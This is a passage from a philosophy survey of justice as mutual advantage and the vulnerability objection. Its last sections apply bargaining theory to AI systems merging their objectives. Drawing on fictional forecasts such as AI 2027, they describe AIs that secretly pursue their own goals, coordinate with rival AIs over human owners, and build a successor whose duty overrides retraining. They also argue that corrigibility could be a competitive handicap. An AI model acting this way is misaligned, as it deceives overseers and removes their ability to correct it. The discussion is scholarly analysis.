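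Matravers, who is sympathetic to mutual advantage, asked where the equality in Weale's model comes from. He argued that Weale wanted to derive justice without moral premises, yet chose communities of equals as his model because he already associated equality with justice. Weale replied that equal power is a fact about people's relations, and that he was using it to explain a moral idea, much as physicists explain heat by the movement of molecules. He added that people in many cultures think of injustice as an abuse of power.

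The comparison with heat is limited because physicists could measure temperature before they had the molecular theory, so they could check the theory against their measurements. Weale has to check his theory against people's judgements about justice, and people who disagree about bargaining power will also disagree about those judgements. He also admits that contractarians should not have a clear conscience until they have connected justice with the motives of rational agents. A strong party can agree that equals would choose certain terms and still ask why that matters when it has no equals.

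Matravers suggests some prudential answers. The strong may want stable terms, worry about becoming weak later, or depend on the weak more than they realise. He recalls that he and Barry ended a 1998 chapter on international justice with such an argument. They wrote that if moral arguments did not move rich countries to help poor ones, the spread of suitcase nuclear weapons might alert the rich to the danger the poor could pose. Barry was evidently willing to use mutual advantage as a fallback. Matravers concedes that egalitarians will think such an argument supports equality for the wrong reasons.

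In *Democratic justice and contractarian injustice* (2017), Vittorio Bufacchi argues against Weale that mutual advantage and impartiality are incompatible and that Barry's view is preferable to Gauthier's. He also thinks that deliberative democracy requires economic equality as well as equal power.

Whether justice as mutual advantage and justice as impartiality are compatible depends on what one wants to combine. The same terms can satisfy both tests, and a person can comply with them out of both prudence and a sense of fairness. Wolff's pluralism requires little more than that. But the tests give different accounts of what makes the terms just. In an exchange with Weale, Tucker (2025) makes a related point in *Political realism pragmatic genealogy or social contracting*. He argues that even if we can describe a community's norms as a contract, it does not follow that contracting gives them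 their force.

Suppose that A and B are equally strong and agree to a 50-50 split, and that A later becomes much stronger. Justice as mutual advantage then supports A in demanding new terms, unless something like Gauthier's proviso or a concern for stability restrains A. Impartialists don't count a better chance of winning a war as a reason to change the terms.

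## Parties with nothing to offer, the objection and the replies, 1990 to 2022

In Barry's argument about domination, the weak party, B, still had something to take, because A could gain by forcing B to work. H has nothing that A and B want and cannot cause them any trouble. According to the vulnerability objection, justice as mutual advantage implies that nobody owes such a party anything.

### Buchanan on contribution and rights

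Allen Buchanan developed the objection in "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990). He rejects what he calls the reciprocity thesis, that people have rights to social resources only if they contribute, or at least could contribute, to the cooperative surplus. He uses "reciprocity" more broadly than Barry did, because he thinks there are two ways to arrive at this thesis.

In the self-interested version, being just must be rational, and an act is rational only if it serves the agent's own interests. People who cannot make a net contribution have nothing to bargain with, so a rational bargain gives them nothing. Buchanan's main example of this version is Gauthier, and Lister treats it as what Barry called mutual advantage. In the fair version, people who benefit from others' efforts in a joint scheme owe those others something in return. By the same reasoning, the others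 owe them something only insofar as they contribute too. This version is close to Barry's justice as reciprocity and does not assume that people are self-interested.

The reciprocity thesis is easy to confuse with the more modest claim that people who produce something together needn't share it with those who didn't help. Lina Eriksson (2024), in *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta* (Swedish for "justice as mutual advantage"), imagines five people who grow tomatoes together because each is bad at some part of the work. An outsider who did none of it can ask for tomatoes, but he can't call it unjust if they refuse. Buchanan can accept this, because growers may have a special claim to their crop even if everyone also has a right to some minimum. The reciprocity thesis denies that right, so someone too severely disabled from birth ever to contribute has no claim even to minimal support, however rich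 her society is. Eriksson adds that the intuition about the tomatoes is weaker if the outsider wanted to help but couldn't, and especially weak if he has no other way to survive.

Gauthier applied the thesis to moral rights, not just to shares of wealth. Buchanan concludes that, on this view, people could use non-contributors in experiments on pain, or kill them for food, without violating any right. He assumes that being able to contribute is enough to have rights, since a rule that counted only actual contributions would leave ordinary children without rights until they produced more than they consumed. Gauthier did not think old people were a problem, because they had earned their care by working earlier. He thought severe disability was the hard case, and wrote that talk of helping people to lead productive lives, when they need more than they could ever produce, "conceals an issue which,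 understandably, no one wants to face".

The fair version is perhaps harder to defend than the self-interested one. A self-interested bargainer can at least say that he had no reason to include a disabled person, but someone who cares about fairness needs a further argument that it is fair to give nothing to a person who would have contributed if she could.

Buchanan's alternative is subject-centred justice, under which a being's basic rights rest on its needs, or on capacities other than its power to help or harm. He calls this power a "strategic" capacity because a being can use it to influence self-interested agents. Subject-centred theories all exclude strategic capacities as a basis for rights, but they differ on what the basis should be. If H is a herd of animals, it would have claims under a theory based on the capacity to suffer, but might not under one based on the capacity for moral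 reasoning.

### Choosing who can contribute

Buchanan's other argument relies less on our finding these conclusions repugnant. He points out that whether someone can contribute depends on the scheme of cooperation as well as on her abilities. Modern societies classify many people with intellectual disabilities as incompetent and bar them from making contracts, managing property and sometimes marrying. In a traditional peasant village, many of them might have been full participants. Mild intellectual disability combined with dyslexia can exclude someone from a society that requires people to follow written instructions, but it might hardly matter among hunter-gatherers.

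People can choose, within limits, how complicated their cooperative scheme is. More able people often benefit from a demanding scheme, and they may exclude less able people to avoid errors and delays, not for those people's protection. Buchanan thinks that setting the level of skill required means deciding whose interests count for more, which is a question of justice. A theory that gives rights only to contributors cannot answer that question, because it assumes a scheme that already determines who the contributors are.

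Suppose A and B can choose between two schemes. The fast one produces 100 units, but H cannot take part in it. The slow one produces 96 units, 6 of which depend on H's work. Under the slow scheme, H contributes and so has something to bargain with. A and B will choose the fast scheme, because it gives them 50 units each, while the slow one would give them only 48 each even if H got nothing. Afterwards they can truthfully say that H contributes nothing, but this is true only because they chose the fast scheme.

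A contractarian could reply that the parties also bargain over which scheme to adopt, and that H has no bargaining power at that stage either. This is consistent, but it means that H is excluded because it lacks power over the rules, not because it is unable to do useful work. A defender of the fair version of reciprocity cannot easily give the same reply. If A and B are supposed to treat H fairly, they can't excuse its exclusion on the grounds that it doesn't contribute, because their own decision caused that.

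### Nussbaum and the people left out of the contract

Martha Nussbaum extended the criticism to Rawls in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She argued that social contract theories deal badly with disabled people, people in poorer countries and animals. In her view, this is partly because they do not separate the question of who chooses the principles of justice from the question of whom the principles are for. They imagine roughly equal adults, able to cooperate productively, choosing principles for dealing with one another. Anyone else has to wait for a later stage of the theory or rely on charity.

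The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Disability and Justice* similarly distinguishes being a party to the contract from being subject to its principles. It also warns that philosophers have long used disability as a convenient example and have only recently begun to take disabled scholars and activists seriously.

In a passage that Sugden quotes, Rawls says he is putting aside until later people whose disabilities are so severe that they cannot be cooperating members of society in the usual sense. Stark, in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, finds a tension in Rawls, who seems to base people's claims on their being persons, as Kant did, but also accepts Hume's idea that justice applies only among people of roughly equal ability.

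Nussbaum objected to the Kantian part as well. If justice is owed only to those who can form a view of the good life and have a sense of justice, people with serious mental impairments seem to have no claim to it. She also thought that measuring advantage by income and similar goods overlooks that someone with a disability may need more money to do the same things. Her own approach, which is subject-centred in Buchanan's terms, entitles everyone to a threshold level of central capabilities, such as bodily health, play and relationships with others.

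Lister reports replies on Rawls's behalf from Samuel Freeman and Jonathan Quong. Freeman points out that Rawls thought moral capacities were sufficient for being owed justice, but not that they were necessary. Freeman would also let legislators provide for disability by asking what insurance people would have bought without knowing their own risks. Quong relies on a natural duty to help people in distress, which the state may enforce when many people must contribute to fulfill it. Lister thinks both proposals will look ad hoc as long as Rawls's basic principles apply only to fully cooperating members of society.

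A theorist like Gauthier cannot use any of this, because he cannot assume a natural duty to help. Separating the two questions that Nussbaum thinks contract theories confuse would not help him much either. A and B could let a guardian speak for H, but the guardian would have nothing to offer in return for the 2 units H needs. A guardian would be much more useful under Scanlon's test, because the others would have to answer her objections even if she had nothing to offer.

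### Nothing to give and nothing to threaten

Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, distinguishes two kinds of weakness. A party may be unable to add to the stock of resources, or it may be unable to threaten or inconvenience anyone. The second kind matters because a party can contribute by not doing something. When Braithwaite's musicians take turns, each contributes by keeping quiet on the other's evenings. People who could steal or kill contribute by refraining, but someone who could do no damage can't contribute in this way.

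A party may be unable to contribute or unable to defend itself without being both. A saboteur may produce nothing, but others may still have a reason to buy him off. A skilled worker who cannot defend herself may get nothing for her skill if others can force her to work. Gauthier imagined purple people dealing with green people. As Buchanan reads the passage, no moral constraint limits what the purple people may do to the green people if the purple people have nothing to gain from them, or can gain from them without giving anything back.

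Few people are completely helpless in either way. For Eriksson, self-interested agents care about whether including someone makes everyone else's share larger or smaller. Some philosophers have argued that far fewer people would make it smaller than critics suppose. Stephen Hawking had a severe physical disability and made great contributions to physics. Ramps or rehabilitation allow many other people to work. But self-interested agents would pay for the ramps only if the extra contributions were worth more than the ramps cost.

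Other proposals broaden what counts as a contribution. Silvers and Francis (2005), in *Justice through Trust*, discuss the complaint that bargaining for mutual advantage excludes "outliers" from equal justice. According to Eriksson, they suggest that disabled people can contribute by trusting others, which raises the general level of trust. She doubts that self-interested people would give anything in return for this, since anyone can be trusting and not all disabled people are.

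Love and care raise a similar problem, because they benefit the people who receive them but give everyone else little reason to share. Eriksson also worries that such a bargain would harm the relationship. If a woman loses her right to food when her brother stops feeling loved, she risks losing it by being in a bad mood or asking to be left alone, while he can mistreat her without risking his own share.

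Another suggestion is that people contribute by obeying the law. Eriksson replies that others would have reason to reward this only if those people could do serious damage by breaking it, so a person's claim to resources would depend on her capacity for blackmail. Self-interested people might instead agree not to commit crimes against anyone who commits none. That would still not feed someone who cannot work. H could not get even this protection from A and B, because they have nothing to fear from H.

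### The provider-recipient game

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Peter Vanderschraaf (2011) argued that the objection presupposes a "Contribution Requirement", under which only people who can and do contribute are owed a share of the surplus. He thought a theory of mutual advantage could do without this requirement, and he did not look for hidden contributions by the vulnerable.

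In *Strategic Justice* (2019), Vanderschraaf describes justice as a set of conventions. A convention, in his sense, is one of several stable solutions to a problem in which people's interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Everyone who follows the rules does better than they would without rules, and anyone who breaks them can expect others to stop showing restraint towards him. Vanderschraaf points out that this account leaves open how to treat someone who can neither keep the rules nor break them.

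To show that the rules could include such people, he describes a game that members of a community play repeatedly, with no fixed end. In each round, every member meets a partner, and chance determines their roles. A provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer. An active recipient can accept or reject the offer, and rejecting it destroys the whole good. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider could keep everything.

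Vanderschraaf's solution depends on the members' records. A member is guilty if she has ever offered less than half to an innocent member, and innocent otherwise. They then follow two rules:

- A provider offers half to an innocent recipient, active or inactive, and nothing to a guilty one.
- An active recipient accepts any offer from an innocent provider and rejects any offer from a guilty one, however generous.

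The inactive recipient cannot punish a greedy provider, so everyone else punishes her later. A provider who keeps the whole good gets nothing when she next needs help, and active recipients destroy what she produces.

A simple case shows why members might accept these rules. Suppose the good has size 1, each member is a provider half the time and an inactive recipient the other half, and utility is the square root of the amount received, as in the earlier case of a risk-averse B. If providers keep everything, a member's utility is 1 as a provider and 0 as a recipient, or 0.5 on average. If providers share equally, her utility is √0.5, about 0.71, in both roles. She therefore does better on average under sharing, even though she gets less whenever she is the provider.

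She must also have a reason to follow the rule when it is her turn to provide. If she keeps the whole good, she gains about 0.29 immediately but becomes guilty. In this simple case, she can still keep what she produces, but nobody will share with her, so her average falls from 0.71 to 0.5. The loss of about 0.21 a round outweighs the gain if the game has at least a 59% chance of continuing after each round.

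The whole benefit comes from insurance. If each member valued every unit equally, as A and B do, she would average 0.5 whether providers shared or not. Two paperclip maximisers that alternated between these roles would gain nothing by insuring each other against inactivity.

The value of insurance also depends on how often a member expects to need it. Vanderschraaf considers someone who meets only inactive recipients whenever she provides. According to Eriksson, she still gains from a rule of sharing with everyone if she is inactive more than 29.29% of the time. Square-root utility gives the same threshold if she provides the rest of the time, because her average utility is 1 minus the fraction of time she is inactive if she keeps everything, and 0.7071 if she shares. A member who is almost never inactive would therefore prefer not to share.

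### People who will never be providers

Eriksson grants that the model explains why people would share with someone who happens to be ill or injured. But Vanderschraaf meant it to cover people who are vulnerable all their lives, and she thinks the reason to share with them disappears once others can identify them. Suppose one in ten of the recipients that providers meet is permanently inactive, and everyone knows which ones. The table shows what each ordinary member can expect under three rules.

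| Rule for providers | As provider | As recipient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Share with everyone | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Share with everyone except the permanently inactive | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Ordinary members do much better by sharing with everyone than by sharing with nobody, but they do slightly better still by excluding the permanently inactive. They lose no insurance by doing so, because a permanently inactive member will never be able to share with them. The excluded members would go from 0.71 to nothing, and the others would gain about 0.01 each.

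Vanderschraaf can reply that sharing with everyone remains an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. A provider has a good reason not to neglect a permanently inactive member if the others would punish her for it. Eriksson does not deny this, but she objects that people can sustain almost any behaviour with the right punishments. She therefore asks why self-interested people would choose to punish this neglect, when they would all do better under a rule that let them leave the permanently inactive out.

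Self-interest might still favour including permanently inactive people for two reasons. First, if members could not tell who was permanently inactive, they would have to share with all inactive people or none, and they would probably choose all. Eriksson thinks, however, that severe and permanent disabilities are usually easy to recognise in practice. Second, excluding a few people might cost more than serving them. She answers that many social programmes provide specifically for people with such disabilities, and a society could save money by cancelling those programmes.

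Eriksson also argues that Vanderschraaf imports a moral assumption when he replaces the Contribution Requirement with a weaker condition, that people must contribute if they can. Self-interested agents have no reason to prefer this condition, even though it sounds fair. Lister can justify much the same condition by appeal to mutual recognition, since a person who cannot contribute shows nobody any disrespect. Vanderschraaf cannot, because his theory does not have mutual recognition as its purpose. Vanderschraaf had criticised Gauthier for building property rights into the starting point of the bargain, which he thought made Gauthier's theory no longer purely one of mutual advantage. Eriksson thinks Vanderschraaf's theory is open to the same criticism.

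Weithman (2021) makes a related argument about a different part of the theory. Vanderschraaf narrows down the possible conventions by requiring that people not need to renegotiate when the surplus grows or shrinks. He presents this requirement as a technical condition, but Weithman thinks its plausibility depends on principles prior to the conventions.

Vanderschraaf worried in 2011 that the theory might include too many beings instead of too few. He argued that if people can have a share without contributing, a society based on mutual advantage might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some non-human animals. A further difficulty for his reply is that something other than contribution must then determine who is included, and the obvious candidates are the needs and capacities that Buchanan's subject-centred theories appeal to.

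### Possible, guaranteed or likely

The success of Vanderschraaf's reply depends on which form of the objection it has to answer. Van Schoelandt (2022) distinguishes three in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*. The first is that a theory of mutual advantage cannot possibly protect vulnerable people. A single counterexample is enough to answer this objection, and the provider-recipient game is one.

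The second form of the objection is that mutual advantage may protect parties with nothing to offer but does not guarantee their protection. Jeppe von Platz raised it in 2022. He accepted that the game shows that concern for the vulnerable is possible in some situations, but argued that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone, vulnerable or not, in all relevant situations. Van Schoelandt agrees that mutual advantage cannot provide a guarantee, so its defenders have to argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a conception of justice.

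Gauthier would probably have rejected the demand outright. In a passage that Van Schoelandt quotes, he tells readers to trust "theory rather than intuition" and to ask what weight their moral intuitions can have if morality is part of rational choice. This is a reasonable answer for someone already confident of the theory. It is less useful to Vanderschraaf, who, according to Eriksson, adjusts his theory partly to fit our judgements about justice and so cannot dismiss them when they count against it.

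The third form of the objection concerns how likely inclusion is, given that it is possible. Van Schoelandt thinks this calls for research into what makes societies more or less likely to include vulnerable people, and into what makes people vulnerable. Eriksson's argument suggests that inclusion is more likely when people are uncertain about their own future, when permanent weakness is hard to detect, and when people would lose a lot by excluding others. None of these conditions holds for A and B, who know that they will never be in H's position, can easily tell H apart from each other, and lose nothing by leaving H out.

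Eriksson suggests that Vanderschraaf's model might work better as an explanation of why people feel they should share. Over most of human history, it may not have been worth keeping track of who was permanently disabled and who was only ill, so people who shared with both could have done well. On this account, people's sense that the vulnerable have a claim came from mutual advantage, even though mutual advantage doesn't support that claim in every case. But explaining how people came to hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is true, or give any reason to expect it in an agent with a different history.

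A society might reliably share with its vulnerable members without owing it to them. Van Schoelandt notes that the other members could instead owe it to one another to provide these benefits. In Vanderschraaf's game, a provider who gives nothing to an inactive recipient breaks a rule that benefits all the active members, but she does not necessarily wrong the recipient. For critics such as Buchanan, much of what it means to have a right is that others wrong you when they violate it.

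### Sugden on duties of humanity

Sugden thinks Vanderschraaf was trying to prove something he did not need to prove. Sugden uses an earlier game of his own, based on how workers in some British working-class communities before the welfare state took up a collection when one of them was too sick to work. In the game, one randomly chosen worker is sick in each period, and a worker who fails to contribute when he should loses his good standing and with it his right to be helped. As long as the game is likely enough to continue, each worker has an interest in contributing.

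Sugden then adds a few vulnerable workers who fall sick as often as the rest but can never contribute. The practice can still be stable if the rule always counts them as in good standing and there are not too many of them. He accepts the mathematical point behind Vanderschraaf's reply, but he doesn't think it makes the relationship mutually advantageous. He supposes that mutual aid begins with unspoken agreements between pairs of people, like Hume's two farmers who help each other with the harvest. An able worker would have a reason to make such an agreement with another able worker, but not with somebody who could never help him.

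Sugden suggests that ordinary human psychology leads people to include the vulnerable. Once everyone follows the rule that people who are not sick should contribute, it is a small step to the rule that people who are not sick should contribute if they can. Workers may also feel that it is inhumane to deny such important insurance to people who can't pay for it through no fault of their own. Once the wider rule exists, each worker has an interest in following it and people feel morally obliged to do so. Sugden isn't sure what calling this an obligation of justice would add.

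Sugden also gives a historical reason for reading Hume's duties of humanity as strict. Eighteenth-century British law required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants from local taxes, and Hume may have seen such laws as expressing a duty of humanity. So we can't assume that people are less protected when the duty to help them is called humanity rather than justice.

Eriksson thinks the name matters because calling a system unjust challenges its legitimacy in a way that calling it ungenerous does not. She also argues that people who can demand their share are in a stronger position than people who must appeal to others' kindness, and that charity rarely secures a decent life for everyone who needs it. Sugden could answer that the parish tax was compulsory, so its recipients did not depend on their neighbours' goodwill.

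Their disagreement is partly about politics and partly about what "justice" means. Whichever word we use, Sugden's explanation depends on people who sympathise with one another and extend their rules beyond the cases in which those rules arose.

### Gauthier's later revisions

Gauthier revised his theory in "Twenty-Five On" (2013), written about 25 years after *Morals by Agreement*. He no longer thought that agents who interact should each maximise their own utility. Instead, he thought they should look for a Pareto optimal outcome that they could all accept as fair, and each should do their part to bring it about if the others do theirs. He came to call this "agreed Pareto-optimization".

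Under the revised theory, A should keep a 50-50 agreement with B even if A could gain by secretly cheating, because 50-50 is an outcome both could agree on. Gauthier no longer has to show that acting on a disposition is rational because acquiring it was. But the revised theory is less ambitious than the original, since an egoist can ask why she should accept the new standard.

Maximin proportionate gain replaced minimax relative concession. A party's proportionate gain is its gain from the agreement divided by the largest gain it could have claimed, and the principle makes the smallest such fraction as large as possible. Proportionate gain equals 1 minus relative concession, so the two principles give the same division if the parties' claims stay the same.

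Neither revision gives H a claim by itself. But suppose that A and B start from peaceful separation, with 10 units of surplus to divide, and treat H as a full party that has no use for more than 2 units. A and B could each claim all 10, and H could claim 2. Maximin proportionate gain would give each of them about 45% of its claim, so H would get roughly 0.9 units. In *Morals by Agreement*, however, Gauthier allowed people to claim only surplus that they help to produce, which reduces H's claim to zero. This limit, rather than the formula for dividing the surplus, excludes H. If A and B are self-interested, they would have no reason to relax the limit, because they can produce the same surplus without H and keep all of it.

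## Merging the objectives of AI systems, 2017 to 2026

Gauthier's parties must keep dealing with each other after they make an agreement. Ten years before Alexander's essay, the cryptographer Wei Dai suggested that AIs might avoid this. His message to the SL4 mailing list, *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs, but the managers of the larger company may not serve its owners faithfully. Two AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions and giving it everything they owned and knew.

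Dai thought AIs building a new AI together would need to check it only once, during construction, which seemed to him much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He suggested that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into one. Minds that could not merge but could edit themselves might all adopt the same combined utility function, with a trusted third party verifying the change. He noticed that this process could stall once only two groups remained, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

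Dai returned to the idea in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. The economist Robin Hanson had compared a future run by robots to retirement in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need their hosts to obey laws that protect property. The hosts may obey these laws if they use the same ones to keep the peace among themselves. By this argument, H could benefit from rules that A and B need to keep the peace with each other. Dai answered that AIs that can merge will not need laws for this purpose.

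He also saw a problem for people who want to build corrigible AI, which lets humans shut it down or change how it works. Such an AI could apparently not merge with one that does not accept human correction. If merging gives AIs a competitive advantage, this safety feature would put corrigible AIs at a disadvantage.

### Why every efficient merger has weights

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, expressed the idea mathematically in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017). He had human parties in mind, such as two nations deciding whether to deploy one powerful AI together, or a couple buying a household robot. If the parties cannot agree on what the machine should do, each may get its own, which for nations could mean an arms race.

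In Critch's model, a machine receives observations and chooses actions over a fixed number of steps. A policy is a rule that tells it what to do after every possible history. Each party has its own utility function, U₁ or U₂, and its own beliefs about how the world works. It can therefore calculate the utility it expects from any policy π, which we can write as E₁[U₁; π] or E₂[U₂; π]. Critch's Lemma 3 states that π is Pareto optimal if and only if there are two weights, neither of them negative and together adding up to 1, for which π maximises

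w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π]

(Critch calls a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both parties. On the stricter definition used so far, every Pareto optimal policy still maximises some weighted sum, but a policy that maximises a sum with a zero weight may not be Pareto optimal.)

The proof is geometric. Each policy is a point, with the first party's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the second party's on the vertical axis. The machine can choose between two policies at random before it starts, so it can reach every point on the line between their points. The set of reachable points therefore has no dents. At any point on its upper-right edge, some line touches the set without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

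If the parties have the same beliefs, the two expectations combine into one, and the machine maximises the expected value of a single, fixed utility function, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. The economist John Harsanyi had earlier defended such sums as a way to combine a group's interests, and Dai's third AI would maximise one.

The lemma does not determine the weights, because it holds for every point on the edge. The parties must first choose a point, and the weights then describe the slope of the edge there. Even a policy that serves only the first party has weights, 1 and 0. Critch remarks that two nations would hardly agree to it, and he leaves the choice to bargaining. Nash's rule, Gauthier's rule and an impartial arbitrator would each pick a point, and each choice could be written as a pair of weights. So the theorem gives A a reason to want some weighted merger, but no one a reason to set the weights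 by the odds of winning a war.

### Weights and shares

Parties that agree on weights of 0.6 and 0.4 may not get 60% and 40% of the resources. If the successor has 100 units to divide between A's aim and B's, the split depends on how much each party values additional units.

| Each party's utility | What the successor maximises | A's units | B's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of units | 0.6a + 0.4b | 100 | 0 |
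| The square root of the units | 0.6√a + 0.4√b | 69 | 31 |
| The logarithm of the units | 0.6 log a + 0.4 log b | 60 | 40 |

In the first row, a unit adds 0.6 to the total if it goes to A and 0.4 if it goes to B, so the successor gives every unit to A. In the other rows, each extra unit matters less to a party the more it already has, so the successor divides the units until moving one either way would not raise the total. A then gets (0.6 ÷ 0.4)² = 2.25 times as many units as B with square roots, and 1.5 times as many with logarithms. The shares match the weights only with logarithms.

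Alexander's AIs presumably belong in the first row, since a paperclip maximiser tries to make as many paperclips as possible. If their child gave the paperclip utility function a weight of 0.6 and the thumbtack one 0.4, and all matter suited both products equally well, it would make no thumbtacks, so the thumbtack AI would do better to fight.

Equal weights do not solve this. The successor would maximise half the total number of units, which is the same however it divides them, so it has no reason to prefer 60-40 to 100-0. Critch lists this among the limits of his result. All the points on a flat stretch of the edge may score equally under the weights, and some of them may leave one party worse off than if it had refused to cooperate. B, for example, prefers war to any deal that gives it fewer than 32 units. Critch suggests changing the utility functions slightly so that the edge curves.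 The parties could also draw lots, with a 60% chance that the successor works only for A, or instruct the successor to spend 60 units on A's aim and 40 on B's.

The edge can also curve because some matter is better for one purpose than for the other, as Alexander supposed. With weights of 0.6 on paperclips and 0.4 on thumbtacks, the successor would use a piece of matter for thumbtacks only if it could make more than 1.5 times as many thumbtacks from it as paperclips. How much each side gets would then depend on what the universe is made of, which the AIs might not know when they sign.

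The weights also have no meaning until the parties fix a scale for their utilities. If B counts half-units instead of units, every number in its utility function doubles. The successor now maximises 0.6a + 0.8b and gives everything to B, although B's preferences have not changed. A weighted merger therefore needs a common unit of utility, as Braithwaite's case of the two musicians did.

### Parties with different beliefs

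In his main result, Critch proves that when parties disagree about the facts, a Pareto optimal machine must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to the machine's observations so far, given the machine's actions.

Suppose the weights start out equal, and the machine makes an observation that A had given a probability of 0.8 and B 0.4. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for B. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives new weights of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. A second observation with the same probabilities would make them 4/5 and 1/5, and after ten such observations A would have 99.9% of the weight. A party that had given zero probability to something that then happened would permanently lose all its weight.

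The arithmetic is the same as in Bayesian updating, the standard method for revising beliefs in light of evidence, but here the machine changes whose aims it serves as well as which predictions it relies on. Critch acknowledges that this is a little counterintuitive and explains it as a way to settle bets.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, while Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. The robot could give the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 they would get from sharing. A robot with fixed weights cannot follow this policy. If the weights are close to equal, it always shares the cake, and if one weight is above 2/3, it always gives the whole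 cake to the same person.

This also corrects a detail in Dai's 2008 message. Dai specified that the merged AI should average the two parties' beliefs as well as their utility functions. For Alice and Bob, averaging their beliefs gives a 50% chance of red, and a robot with equal weights would share the cake whatever it saw. Both would consider this worse than the bet.

Alice and Bob can't both be right. If red and green are equally likely, each will get an average of 15 from the bet, which is less than they would get from sharing. The policy is Pareto optimal only according to the beliefs they held when they chose it. The loser may have good reason to regret the deal later, when the machine is working mostly for the other person.

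In a merger between AIs, weights initially based on military strength would therefore shift towards whichever parent understood the world better. The change could be abrupt. If A and B value every unit equally and start with equal weights, the single observation that moved the weights to 2/3 and 1/3 would send every unspent unit to A.

All of this assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, an assumption Critch calls critical. If Bob has seen things that Alice has not, she will want to learn from him and might give up some of her weight in exchange. Two superintelligences that shared everything they knew might have few disagreements left to bet on.

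### Joint successors in two scenarios

The best-known description of such a deal is in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from April 2025 with two endings. In the ending where the United States and China keep racing, both countries depend on AIs that secretly pursue their own goals. These AIs propose replacing themselves with a single successor, Consensus-1. Its designers publicly present it as wanting both countries to flourish, "along with everyone else", but it actually "inherits the distorted values of both parents". The scenario describes a merger of objectives but doesn't say whether they were weighted in proportion to power.

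In the other ending, power does determine the terms, but the AIs do not merge their objectives. The American AI, Safer-4, serves its owners, while the Chinese AI cares about neither country. Because the American side is stronger, Safer-4 gets the rights to most resources in space and the Chinese AI gets the rest. According to a footnote, the AIs settle the exact shares by something closer to a game-theoretic calculation than to ordinary negotiation. The Chinese AI will even accept the overthrow of China's government in return for a few per cent more. Consensus-1's purpose in this ending is to enforce the treaty, and that duty overrides any later orders or retraining.

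The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) varies the story with three AIs. Deep-2 and Agent-4 have built up weapons but put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. Deep-2 still gets 50% of space and Agent-4 gets 25%, leaving 25% for Elara-3, which serves the United States and its allies. The weaker pair can ask for more than their strength would justify because Elara-3 dislikes risk and wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. Consensus-1 is again an enforcer.

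These stories are fictional. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project, commented that events in the later one felt a bit too fast and too optimistic to him. The stories are useful as examples of what a deal would have to specify. Only one of the three Consensus-1s has a mixed objective. The other two divide resources by treaty, which avoids having to translate shares into weights.

### Checking code and replacing hardware

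Agents that can read each other's code could keep agreements they would otherwise be tempted to break. In an open-source game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other before it acts. In the earlier agreement, A and B get 50 units each if both cooperate and 45 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 60 and the other gets 30. Suppose B submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. If A submits the same program, both cooperate and get 50. If A submits anything else, B's program cheats and A gets at most 45. Neither can gain by changing programs, so the pair of programs is called a program equilibrium. The programs only have to compare two texts, rather than recognise a disposition as Gauthier's constrained maximisers had to.

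Comparing texts is a fragile test, because a single misplaced comma would make the programs cheat each other. More flexible programs try to predict what the other will do, but they can be wrong. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well large language models (LLMs) predict and classify such programs, and studied the programs that LLM agents wrote for games between pairs and in evolving populations. Cooperative strategies emerged, but so did deceptive and payoff-maximising ones, which suggests that open code allows cooperation but does not guarantee it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that such games are a good setting for studying and steering cooperation.

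A merger is also harder to verify than a move in an open-source game, where the programs that run are exactly the ones the players submitted. An AI that receives a rival's code cannot be sure that the rival is running it. Dai's proposal to inspect a new AI during construction deals with this problem. But the merging AIs must also understand what they are inspecting, and a modern AI's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like an ordinary program.

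An appendix to *AI 2027* says that nobody can yet build an AI that reliably carries out such a compromise, but predicts that this will become easy once people know how to align a superintelligence with any written specification. In the 2026 scenario, the three AIs are fairly confident, but not certain, that Consensus-1 has the goals they intended.

Each side must also make sure that the other switches over. The appendix proposes that both gradually replace their computer chips, at the same pace, with new ones that can run only the successor. If one side broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already enforced the agreement, as well as everything the other side has. The successor would also hunt for hidden data centres. This protection is weak at the start, when few chips have been replaced, but neither side has given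 up much by then. The scheme would be less convincing if a small hidden copy could do great damage.

Critch's model also assumes a clear boundary between the machine and its surroundings. He considers this assumption highly inappropriate for a machine that others can copy or simulate, and warns that the parties might unwittingly give it a policy that leaves it open to extortion.

### Hidden strength and arming before talks

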